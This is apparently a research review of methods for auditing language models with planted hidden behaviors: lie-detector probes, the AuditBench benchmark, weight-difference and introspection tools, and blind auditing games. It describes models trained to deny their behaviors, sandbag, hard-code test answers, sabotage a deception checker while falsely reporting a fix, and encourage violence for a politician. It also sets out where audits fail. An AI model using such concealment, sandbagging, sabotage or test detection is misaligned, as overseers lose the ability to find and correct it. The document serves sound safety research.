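In Anthropic's *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of detector. They trained models to read a conversation and judge whether they had lied in it. The conversations came from 12 situations that tempt a model to lie without always instructing it to, such as a chess test with a threat to shut the model down if it plays too well. Training on half the types of lie raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, but the AUROC on the other half leveled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a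 model without this training.

The detectors transferred best between situations that looked alike. Training on one kind of claimed inability helped them detect deliberate losses at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Combining datasets for more variety didn't improve results on new types of deception either.

Natarajan and colleagues asked how much an auditor would gain by choosing a probe for each type of deception. They trained probes with many pairs of instructions, including 16 pairs for particular types such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth. The single probe that did best on a validation set raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Using the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797 instead.

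The gain of 0.108 is partly due to hindsight, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset using results on that same dataset. When they picked it using half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so its advantage was at least partly real. On artificial datasets where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. But someone auditing for an unknown conditional behavior doesn't know which type of deception to choose a probe for.

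A competition in July 2026 shows how much the choice of validation set matters. Nineteen teams built lie detectors for three families of models and tested them on two hidden datasets. The organizers provided a basic AI judge that only reads the conversation. EleutherAI, a research group whose entry led for most of the month, reports that this judge had an average AUROC of 0.961 on one dataset and between 0.53 and 0.61 on the other. EleutherAI later ran five of its linear probes on a broad collection of deception datasets, and each worked very well on some but gave significantly reversed results on at least one. Its final entry used a single probe, and only for conversations that involved tools and made no factual claim the judge could check.

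### Models that may not be lying

Some of these failures may reflect errors in the labels. A statement is a lie only if the model represents it as false, and Smith and colleagues argued that this is hard to establish. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a second model reviewed them with fuller information. In one of their settings, the model picks a wrong answer marked with a star, then invents a reason that doesn't mention the star. They point out that the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no information about the star's effect on the answer. If so, the explanation is labeled deceptive even though there is no deception for the detector to find.

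*Did you lie?* reports problems with the labels in Liars' Bench too. For Llama's answers to harmful users, an automated review disputed the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the cases labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would score an AUROC of about 0.77 on this data. Goyal and colleagues' probes scored 0.49, so even then, label errors would explain only about half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

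Planted behaviors also have labeling problems. The institute's researchers surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. For three families, including AuditBench, the builders had checked only that the model showed the behavior. One earlier model was supposed to believe that its user was a woman, but in new situations it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Even without any planted behavior, Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many of these models, falsely confessed to each of four AuditBench behaviors on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them.

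The researchers therefore built 13 models of their own from two versions of the open model Qwen. These models reason about their hidden behavior before denying it. Some of the planted behaviors were conditional, such as making math mistakes only when the question is in English, or favoring Anthropic's researchers, a behavior taken from AuditBench. The researchers discarded examples in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

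They also tested whether some of the beliefs affected tasks outside the training data. For example, they asked the models with a belief about the user's gender to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. On such tasks, the belief showed in 60% of cases for the older version of Qwen and 78% for the newer one. On 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

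The table compares three detectors on lies the researchers requested in a prompt and on the trained models' denials. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
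| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using 50 unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The detectors therefore still performed poorly with better labels. A model that judged the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this test favored it because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

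The two probes have the same AUROC on the trained models, but one has a balanced accuracy barely above chance. Much of its failure must come from the threshold, which the researchers set using ordinary chat. A better threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy, but an auditor would need examples of the hidden behavior to choose one.

To separate the effect of training from the effect of the subject, the researchers also prompted an untrained Qwen model with the instructions about gender. The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it failed on this kind of lie even when the model hadn't been trained to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted model, so its weaker result on the trained models is probably due to the training.

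### How much the condition itself explains

Narrow training data best explains most failures on new types of lie. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each test dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect those lies, but the standard probes had learned to use something else. Adding more types of lie to the training data may not solve this, since it didn't help Hopkins and colleagues. Results are more promising when the training set breaks a particular correlation, such as the one between telling the truth and following instructions, which can be broken by including true answers that disobey the instruction.

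Bad labels make some of the other results hard to interpret, especially those for role-play and the older model organisms. They can't explain the results of the ally and rival experiment, because Jayabahu set the secret bit and so knew its value.

That experiment is the clearest evidence that a condition can cause a failure by itself. The word "rival" reversed the relationship between the true bit and the answer, and a probe trained without that word could not learn the reversal. Adding rival trials fixed the failure, so in one sense it was another case of narrow training data. But developers must already know a hidden condition to add examples of it, whereas they can write more varied lies without that knowledge.

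The studies of planted behaviors give limited evidence about how a condition affects a probe's performance. *Did you lie?* asked each model directly about its hidden behavior, for example whether it underperforms on mathematics questions in English. An auditor who knew what to ask could therefore get the model to lie about a conditional behavior without triggering it. In *Telling FIBS*, the trigger made a large difference to the probe's score for only one of the eight models. None of these studies planted the same lie in an always-on and a conditional form, which would be the most direct way to measure how much the condition matters.

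## A benchmark that runs the same tools on 56 models

AuditBench comes closer than the probe studies to a direct comparison of always-on and conditional behaviors, though it also doesn't plant the same behavior in both forms. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors by the same recipes, some always on and some conditional, and then ran the same tools on every model. They built it to compare tools, but with some caution we can also use it to compare behaviors.

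### Training the models not to confess

The benchmark has 56 models because the researchers planted each behavior in two ways, transcript distillation and synthetic document fine-tuning, and then used two methods to train each resulting model not to confess. All the models start from Llama 3.3 70B.

To produce data for the training against confession, one language model acts out the behavior while another tries to make it admit what it is doing. The questioner may ask directly, set up a role-play or write the opening of the answer itself, for instance a fake private scratchpad that begins to state a secret goal. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 for how much it gives away. The researchers used these conversations in two ways:

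- In the weaker training, another model rewrites every answer that scores 7 or more so that it admits nothing. The target model then learns to imitate the cleaned-up conversations.
- The stronger training uses KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a method that learns from bad examples as well as good ones. It pushes the target model toward the cleaned-up answers and away from the confessions.

Both versions include 1,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior, so that the model keeps the behavior while learning to deny it. In the first release of the models, the stronger training cut the confession rate to about 2% for the document-trained models and 1% for the conversation-trained ones.

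This training matters more for conditional behaviors. A model that flatters everyone will still flatter an auditor who asks it about gardening. But if the auditor never triggers a conditional behavior, a confession is almost the only evidence questioning can produce, apart from leakage.

The stronger training also initially and unintentionally taught some models to finish their answers and then make up the user's reply, because in an average of 11.2% of the training pairs, the "good" example was a user's message instead of an assistant's answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found made-up replies in 2,240 of 11,060 investigation transcripts, all but five of them from models with the stronger training. These replies were unrelated to the hidden behaviors, but a detector that compares altered models with unaltered ones could have scored well by detecting them. The researchers corrected the data,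 retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

### The investigator and its instructions

The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. In all 13 set-ups, it can chat with the target model, set the target's system prompt and hold long conversations. In 12 of them, it has one more tool, such as prefilling, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle. It investigates each model 16 times with each set-up, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

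The agent has more information than an auditor of a commercial model would. Its instructions state that somebody has planted a behavior and that the behavior may need a trigger, and they tell the agent to test a suspected trigger against close variants. It also gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, and all 56 models have a planted behavior. The success rates therefore measure how often the agent can name a behavior it has been told is there, not how often it would report one in a model that has none.

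### The same behaviors, trained differently

The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model, which learned its behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% on the hardest kind, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On those models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and the best tool beat it by only 2.1 percentage points.

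Each group contains the same 14 behaviors, so the number of conditional behaviors can't explain the fall. Someone who validated a tool only on the easiest group could conclude that it works well, then find it useless on models with the same behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues draw this lesson too, and add that nobody knows which of the four recipes best matches the difficulty of auditing a future frontier model.

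Some of the fall may come from how the researchers tuned their tools. They chose the strength of the steering vectors, the filter on the autoencoder's output and the cutoff for the logit lens by trying different values on 12 models, all with the weaker training against confession, so the settings may suit such models better. But tuning can't explain the whole fall, because tools that have no such settings and only prompt the model in unusual ways also gained little or nothing over plain chat on the hardest group.

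Tools that read a model's internals did worse than tools that generate large batches of varied prompts, even on the models that suited them best. This is more surprising because the training against confession targets what a model says under questioning, so it might be expected to leave the internals readable and give the tools that read them an advantage.

### Which behaviors need a context

The table sorts the 14 behaviors by what has to happen in a conversation before they can appear. Sheshadri and colleagues don't group them this way. The grouping is based on their short descriptions of the behaviors, and a few placements are debatable.

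| Behavior | What has to happen first | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters the user | Nothing | Ordinary responses |
| Encourages emotional attachment | Nothing | Ordinary responses |
| Promotes itself | Almost nothing | Ordinary responses |
| Grows more and more peppy | The conversation lasts several turns | Ordinary responses |
| Defers to users who are wrong | The user makes a mistake | Ordinary responses |
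| Defends the dignity of objects | An object comes up | Needs a context |
| Withholds information to protect animals | The user might harm an animal | Needs a context |
| Argues against AI regulation | Specific legislation comes up | Needs a context |
| Favors Russia's interests | The user discusses policy | Needs a context |
| Invents citations | The user asks for sources on AI safety | Needs a context |
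| Fakes solutions by hard-coding test answers | The user sets an impossible programming problem | Needs a context |
| Puts loopholes in reward functions | The user asks for a reward function | Needs a context |
| Hides messages about AI welfare in data | The model believes it is writing synthetic data | Needs a context |
| Praises all work by Anthropic's researchers | The user claims to be one | Needs a context |

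Plain chat reliably found flattery, emotional attachment and self-promotion. It often failed even to bring out hidden messages in data, loyalty to Russia or favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers. On the easiest kind of model, it identified opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs.

The growing pep is an exception. It takes only a few more turns to appear, but even when the agent had summaries describing the mounting enthusiasm, it mistook this for sycophancy and missed the behavior.

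The overall pattern fits the elicitation formula, but AuditBench can't show how much of it the conditions explain, because context, subtlety and expression rate all vary together. The loyalty to Russia appears only in policy discussions, and it is a slight preference that an auditor could overlook even there. The hidden messages appear only in a particular task, and they are also written in numerical character codes.

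To measure expression rate, the researchers gave each model 50 scenarios that should bring out its behavior and had a judge score how strongly it appeared. Every model scored above untrained Llama. This is a much weaker check than matching the rates across models, as Szablewski and colleagues did before comparing theirs. So a conditional behavior in AuditBench could be harder to find partly because it is weaker even when its condition is met.

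Flattery and the favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers are the best pair to compare because both involve being too positive, and they differ mainly in who receives the praise. Flattery is among the easiest behaviors to find through plain chat, while the favoritism is among the hardest. The comparison is imperfect because excessive praise for a piece of research may be less obvious than flattery of the person.

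### Finding the models that favor Anthropic's researchers

The tools that read the model's internals didn't help the agent find this favoritism. Three of them, the autoencoder, the activation oracle and the logit lens, probably didn't help because they run on a fixed set of 50 questions that wouldn't normally meet the condition for it. The questions are general ones about secrets and hidden aims, such as what the model would reveal in debug mode. These three tools could have succeeded only if the planted behavior had left a readable trace on unrelated inputs.

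Opposition to AI regulation did leave such a trace. On the easiest models, the autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent followed them up. It found the behavior in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. Perhaps questions about an AI's hidden aims are close enough to AI policy to activate some of the same features. None of the questions are that close to a condition about the user's employer. But the agent didn't need internals for the regulation models either, because two of the tools that only prompt the model succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

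What worked for the favoritism was having the target model write the user's side of the conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues automated this as follows:

1. A helper model invents 20 or 100 conversation openings. The agent can give it a hint about what to explore.
2. The target model writes the user's next message in each conversation.
3. The agent reads the messages and notices that several of these imaginary users say they work at Anthropic.
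4. It sends similar messages itself and compares the answers with those that users from other AI companies get.

With this tool, the agent identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one.

It works because the trigger is part of the user's message. A chatbot normally writes only the assistant's turns, so someone else has to supply the trigger. But the same network can also predict what a user would write, based on the conversations it learned from. These models had learned from many conversations in which the user worked at Anthropic, so they tend to include the trigger when they write the user's message.

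Even a modest tendency is likely to show up in a batch of messages. If a model mentions Anthropic in one of every 20 user messages it writes, a batch of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one mention, and a batch of 100 has a 99.4% chance. The agent then only has to notice the name and consider whether it matters, without having thought of Anthropic beforehand.

The success on the document-trained model doesn't establish that the tool works regardless of how the researchers planted the behavior, because that model had also seen 1,000 example conversations during its training against confession. A model that had only read documents might write fewer users from Anthropic.

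Both results also come from models with the weaker training against confession. User-turn sampling must have been less useful in the hardest group, where no tool raised the average by more than 2.1 points. If plain chat almost never finds a behavior and a tool finds it in 14 of 16 runs, that alone raises the average over 14 behaviors by about six points. So in the hardest group, either user-turn sampling found the favoritism less often, or the agent found other behaviors less often with it than with plain chat.

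The method also relies on the trigger being common in the data that planted the behavior. In the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents were such a tiny share of the training data that an auditor sampling text from the largest model would probably wait a very long time to see the trigger. There is also no reason to expect a useful hint when a conditional behavior arises by accident, from training data in which the condition did not stand out.

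### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces good evidence but doesn't make the agent more successful. To measure the gap, they ran each tool on fixed inputs without the agent, and a judge who knew the planted behavior decided whether each output would point an uninformed auditor toward that behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent.

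One reason is that the agent doesn't use the tools enough. One tool lets it have the target model continue raw text, outside any conversation, which often exposes behaviors learned from documents. The agent never used this tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. On document-trained behaviors that an automated version of the tool reliably brings out, the agent with the manual version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. The automated version does better because a helper model writes a batch of varied prompts each time.

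A tool can also distract the agent. Steering a model toward honesty often makes it admit to faults it doesn't have, and the agent then spends its time on these. On the easiest models, steering lowered the success rate by 11 points compared with plain chat. Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, lowered it by 5 points. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

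The last difficulty is forming the right hypothesis. In the model that hard-codes test answers, the autoencoder shows features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Anyone who knew the behavior would see the connection, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never gave the model an impossible problem.

This difficulty is greater for a conditional behavior, because evidence about the condition may contain no sign of misbehavior. For instance, a message from an imaginary Anthropic researcher is harmless on its own.

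A small forum study, *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, offers some support for this. It used a language model to describe another model's activations in plain English. One test measured whether a model could guess the behavior from the descriptions alone, and another measured whether a judge who knew the behavior found useful evidence in them.

| Behavior | Guessing from the descriptions | Judge who knows the behavior |
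|---|---|---|
| Loopholes in reward functions | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Opposition to AI regulation | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Favoring Anthropic's researchers | 0.00 | 0.16 |

So the descriptions contained some evidence about these conditional behaviors, but not enough for a model to identify them without already knowing the answer. The study had only five runs per model, so the exact scores may be unreliable. Its judge also had an easier task than a real auditor, who has to recognize clues without knowing which behavior they point to.

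The gap complicates any validation of an auditing tool. Testing the tool alone can overrate it because the test assumes a perfect reader, while testing it with an agent can underrate it because the agent may use it badly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between manual and automated tools to narrow as agents improve, and much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available. A better agent would think of more hypotheses, but it would still need some clue to a condition it had no reason to suspect.

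### Comparing a model with the one it came from

Since the release of AuditBench, researchers have reported much higher success rates on some of its models by also using the original, unaltered model. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* does this with singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simpler parts.

The builders of AuditBench planted their behaviors with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them. If W is one of the original weight matrices and ΔW is its correction, the altered model uses W + ΔW. The decomposition writes the correction as a sum,

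ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + ...,

where the u's and v's are vectors of length 1 and the singular values σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on run from largest to smallest. Each term detects one direction in its input and responds along one direction in its output. The singular value measures how strongly it responds.

The stable rank measures how many of the terms matter. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. With singular values of 10, 3 and 1, for example, the stable rank is (100 + 9 + 1)/100 = 1.1, so the first term makes up nearly all of the correction. In the document-trained models, most corrections have a stable rank between 1 and 2.

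The method, called singular-value truncation, keeps only the first term of every correction. If that term carries the planted behavior and the smaller terms carry the training against confession, removing the smaller terms should leave a model that still has the behavior but no longer hides it. The truncated model then answers 15 questions that invite a confession, and GPT-5 makes ten guesses from the answers.

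In one example, a model that favors Anthropic's researchers was asked about its quirks and gave a bland answer about hedging too much. After truncation, its answer was that it might be too agreeable with users who have certain professional affiliations, and that someone could test this by presenting different personas. This identifies the kind of condition that triggers the behavior but doesn't name Anthropic.

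The success rate was 85% to 98% on document-trained models but only 18% to 38% on conversation-trained ones, which is no real improvement on existing tools. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the original benchmark, because the guesser was a different model and the examples of weight corrections come from smaller Qwen versions of the models.

The failures make sense if truncation works as intended, which at best means restoring the model to how it was before it was trained not to confess. Before that training, document-trained models confessed about half the time, but conversation-trained models did so only about 9% of the time, so there was little confession to recover. The corrections in conversation-trained models are also less concentrated in a single term, which may make the behavior harder to separate from its concealment. The post treats this explanation as an unverified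 hypothesis.

Failures were also most common for behaviors that need a context, such as hidden messages in synthetic data and loopholes in reward functions, while deference to users and emotional attachment had high success rates. The elicitation formula can't directly explain this difference, because truncation works without the trigger being present. But truncation does depend on the model's ability to describe its own behavior, and a model may describe what it does all the time more readily than what it does in one situation.

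AuditBench also suits truncation because each of its models has exactly one planted behavior. In the model with 52 planted beliefs about what AI training rewards, keeping one term revealed none of them. Keeping two or three terms revealed three, with a maximum of ten guesses.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests truncation alongside adversarial decoding, which, much like Goodfire's amplification, exaggerates the difference in next-word scores between the altered model and a reference model. Adversarial decoding performed as well as truncation, and it works without the original model because a model with a safety prompt can serve as the reference. This removes a major practical obstacle to comparing models, since outside auditors often can't access the original.

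Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, instead trained models to report their own behavior. They made about 600 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behavior, and trained a single add-on that makes each version describe what it had learned. They then attached the add-on to the 56 AuditBench models, which were not used to train it, and at least one of its reports was correct for 50 of them. With this tool, the investigator agent's average success rate was 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that reads internals. The comparison appears to use the first release of AuditBench, which predates the correction to the stronger training.

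The training set included 100 models with triggers, such as one that adds mistakes only when someone asks it to fix spelling, which may help with conditional behaviors. The conversation-trained models that favor Anthropic's researchers and those that hard-code test answers never described their behavior when asked directly. With the add-on, they described it in 22% to 26% of their answers.

However, a correct report can leave out the condition that triggers a behavior. Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that refuse harmful requests in plain text but comply when the user writes in a cipher. The add-on revealed the willingness to comply at least once in seven of the nine, but its reports didn't mention the cipher. The researchers attribute the omission to the training data, where the names of the ciphers appeared only in the users' messages, not in the assistant's answers. An auditor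 reading these reports would learn that the model may comply with harmful requests, but not that a cipher triggers it.

The add-on also works less well on behaviors that were there from the start. When Shenoy and colleagues built their training models on top of an AuditBench model, so that its hidden behavior was present throughout, the rate of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. Truncation would not detect such a behavior, because it examines only what changed between the original model and the altered one.

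## Audits of models that misbehave only in certain contexts

AuditBench measures how well a small language model can investigate with one extra tool. Human auditors can change their approach more freely, and several studies have asked them to audit models with planted behaviors. Their results range from complete success to worse than guessing, and much of the difference comes from what they had to find.

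### A hidden objective with visible symptoms

In 2025, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* described a blind auditing game. One team trained a problem into a model, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing what the problem was. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards, including one about chocolate in recipes, and it tended to do whatever it believed would score well. The researchers also trained it never to give scoring well as the reason for its behavior.

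Each of these behaviors appears only in a certain context; the chocolate, for example, appears only in recipes. But there were so many behaviors that anyone who chatted with the model soon noticed something odd. After investigating for a while, each team also learned of one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its cause and list the others. Explaining a behavior they already knew about is a different task from finding a rare one.

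Three of the four teams succeeded by finding the few documents in their sample of the training data that described the 52 beliefs. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes using sparse autoencoder features, but the researchers later discovered that a simple search for text about AI models with concerning behaviors worked just as well. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and notes that a real problem may not come from a small set of documents.

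Two methods of questioning the model in this game avoid its usual role as an assistant. Having it write the user's messages revealed something about the hidden objective in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about the assistant did so in 11.4%. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Both methods worked on the new model at first, but almost never worked after the researchers trained it not to confess. One autoencoder feature still responded when the model acted on its beliefs, though the researchers didn't test whether an uninformed auditor would have understood it.

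### Underperformance that looks like ordinary weakness

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners gave auditors the harder task of finding models that sandbag, or hide their abilities by doing badly on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two games. In each, one team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

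These sandbaggers underperformed by default and showed their full ability only when the prompt contained a password. An auditor who gave them the right test would see the bad behavior without searching for a trigger, but would have difficulty recognizing it.

In the trial game, the auditors confidently identified one of the two sandbaggers because it made mistakes that looked deliberate, such as leaving the last row off a table. They were unsure about the other and raised no false alarms about three ordinary models. For the final game, the first team trained its sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a weaker model. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

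The auditors then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes, and they classified only one of the five models correctly. Trying to make the models incriminate themselves didn't help, because the sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than the benign models. The auditors thought only one model was fit to deploy, and it was a sandbagger. They suspected all three benign models, including a copy of the weak model they were using as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing.

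That sandbagger, called Cedar, underperformed on most of the tests. The other, called Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges that required software tools. Once the auditors had permission to train the models, they fine-tuned four of the five, each time on a single correct solution, and looked for a jump in the scores. Cedar's scores rose even on tests other than the one the solution came from, which exposed it. Oak's score on the hacking challenges didn't improve when the solution came from another test, and the auditors ran out of time before they could try one from the right test. Later analysis showed that this would have raised the score by about 35 percentage points. So the method can expose a broad sandbagger with a solution from almost any test, but a narrow one only if the auditor trains on a solution to the right task.

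Narrow sandbagging was not harder to catch with every method, because the auditors already suspected Oak and had cleared Cedar before they could train the models. Training also caused a false alarm when it raised one benign model's score on a science test by 10 points, and the auditors continued to suspect that model. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly.

### An automated audit for sabotage

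Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source program that came out in October 2025, automates much of this work. The AI company Meridian Labs now develops it with the UK institute's red team. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an audit has four main parts:

1. A person supplies seed instructions, each describing a situation to explore. The program includes more than 170 of them.
2. An auditor model turns each instruction into a realistic scenario and talks to the target model over several turns.
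3. The auditor simulates the results of any tools the target uses, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.
4. A judge model scores the finished conversation against a fixed list of criteria.

Anthropic uses an internal version of Petri to audit its own models before release. The audit of about 2,100 conversations described earlier tested this procedure. Treutlein and colleagues took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with internal knowledge of Anthropic and trained three models from it to sabotage the company's work but behave normally elsewhere. In one conversation, one of these models was asked to repair a crashing program that checks AI output for signs of deception. The model emptied the lists of suspicious phrases that the program searched for, then reported that it had fixed the problem. Another of the models wrote in its reasoning that its hidden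 goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to examine Petri's results for the three saboteurs and two benign models. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance that the model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. He also found plain examples of sabotage by all three saboteurs. This is important because five correct answers would be weak evidence on their own, since coin flips would get all five right one time in 32.

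Petri's overall report exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one that the researchers had trained on the most flagrant examples. The evidence against the other two was lost among thousands of conversations, many of which contained erratic misbehavior that was unrelated to sabotage and also appeared in the benign models.

An average is a poor measure of a conditional behavior. Suppose a judge scores 2,100 conversations from 1 to 10, and in 20 of them the model commits clear sabotage and scores 9, where a benign model would score 3. These 20 raise the average by only about 0.06, whereas an always-on behavior of the same severity would raise it by 6. But if an auditor sorts the conversations by score, the 20 will be near the top. When Bowman sorted conversations this way, the score for bizarre behavior was especially useful.

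Treutlein and colleagues point out that the automated audit would have succeeded on its own if they had compared the saboteurs with the commercial Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less. But the two benign models also scored significantly worse than the commercial one, so an auditor relying on that comparison could have flagged all five models and been unable to tell from the scores which were saboteurs.

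This audit was easier than the description of the saboteurs suggests, because the models did not try to hide their sabotage and a single conversation could be conclusive. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model to be much harder to audit if its sabotage looks like honest mistakes, because an auditor might then have to measure its average performance across tasks. The auditors of Cedar faced this problem and did badly.

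The sabotage also sometimes spread beyond its intended context to coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic, especially when the tasks had the same format as the training examples. Bowman found incriminating conversations both with and without a connection to Anthropic, so Petri didn't always have to convince a model that it was working for Anthropic. This made the saboteurs easier to find, though sabotage outside the intended context was infrequent. On ordinary customers' coding tasks, two of the saboteurs committed flagrant sabotage less than 1% of the time.

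Bowman also knew what to look for. His task was to decide whether each model was a saboteur, and one of Petri's scores was for unprompted sabotage of Anthropic. Such knowledge can raise both the trigger frequency and the recognition rate in the elicitation formula. An auditor with no particular suspicion would have neither advantage, and Petri would have no score for behavior nobody had anticipated, such as sabotage of a different company.

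A model could also escape detection by detecting that it is in a test. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to do this, and they list it as a question for future work. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make its scenarios more realistic so that models are less likely to recognize them as tests. A saboteur that acts only when it has ruled out a test would be much harder to catch than these three.

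### Loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a narrower condition and varied how much the auditor knew. A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or group, in this case a politician the paper calls A. When a user with extreme views wanted to do something drastic that would help A, the models encouraged it, even if it involved violence. They were supposed to refuse if the user was only frustrated, or if the action would help a different politician.

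Lamerton and Roger planted this loyalty in three open Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model showed the behavior in about 70% of test conversations that met the whole condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations about A in which the user either had no extreme views or wanted to act against A, and in at most 1% of those about another politician.

The researchers questioned each model in five ways. They asked about its loyalties directly, wrote the first words of its answer, wrote the opening of a fake private scratchpad, had it continue a text outside any conversation, and let it write the user's messages as well as its own. At each of five levels of auditor knowledge, they wrote ten prompts per method and ran each prompt three times. The prompts revealed more at higher levels.

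The table shows the percentage of answers that exposed the loyalty, with the five methods combined. The last column is for a less selective version of the 7-billion-parameter model, trained without near-miss examples.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Three selective models | Less selective model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
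| 3 | The condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 5 | Both | 11.6% | 6.7% |

At level 4, the highest rate for any single method on any model was 17%, which the researchers got by questioning the middle-sized model directly. Petri didn't help at the first three levels either. Its scores for the loyal models were close to those for untrained ones, and the researchers found no loyal behavior when they read its conversations.

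These figures are rates per answer, so they understate what a whole audit could find at level 4. Between five and nine of each selective model's 150 answers at that level exposed the loyalty, and none of the untrained models' answers did. An auditor who read all 150 would therefore have had some evidence, but might not have known which answers to believe. Over the whole study, an AI judge marked 106 answers as exposing the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger checked these and rejected 35, which they could do because they knew what they had planted.

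### How much the narrow condition explains

The experiment doesn't establish that the models escaped detection because their condition was so narrow. The less selective model is the best evidence against that explanation. It showed the behavior in 39% of conversations where an extreme user wanted to act against A, and in about 19% of those where the action would help another politician, yet it escaped just as completely at the first three levels. At level 4, eight of its 150 answers exposed the loyalty, compared with five for the selective model of the same size, a difference that could easily be chance.

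The less selective model was still fairly narrow, showing the behavior in only 5% of conversations where the user had no extreme views. A better comparison would be a model that favors A in ordinary conversation, with the behavior planted in the same way, but the study didn't include one.

The questioning methods may also have failed for a reason unrelated to the condition. Most of them try to make the model describe its loyalty, and a model can have a habit without being able to describe it. In AuditBench, models that learned their behavior from conversations rarely confessed to it, even before any training against confessing, and Lamerton and Roger's models also learned from conversations. A model that always openly favored A might also fail to describe its loyalty when questioned, but the loyalty would show in its ordinary answers.

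Lamerton and Roger also counted a description of the loyalty as a detection only if it named the politician, the user's extreme views and the encouragement of extreme action. The model had to volunteer all three at level 1, but at level 4 the auditor had already supplied the name. Part of the improvement may come from the model having less to reveal. This can't be the whole explanation, because the auditor at level 3 also supplied one of the three, the extreme views, and still found nothing.

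The small samples also limit the conclusions, since each combination of method, model and level had only 30 answers. Finding nothing in 30 answers is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 11%, and most of the positive results at level 4 fall within that range. Combining the five methods gives 150 answers per model and lowers the limit to about 2.5%, so knowing the politician probably did help. That limit is still somewhat too low, because the 150 answers came from only 50 prompts.

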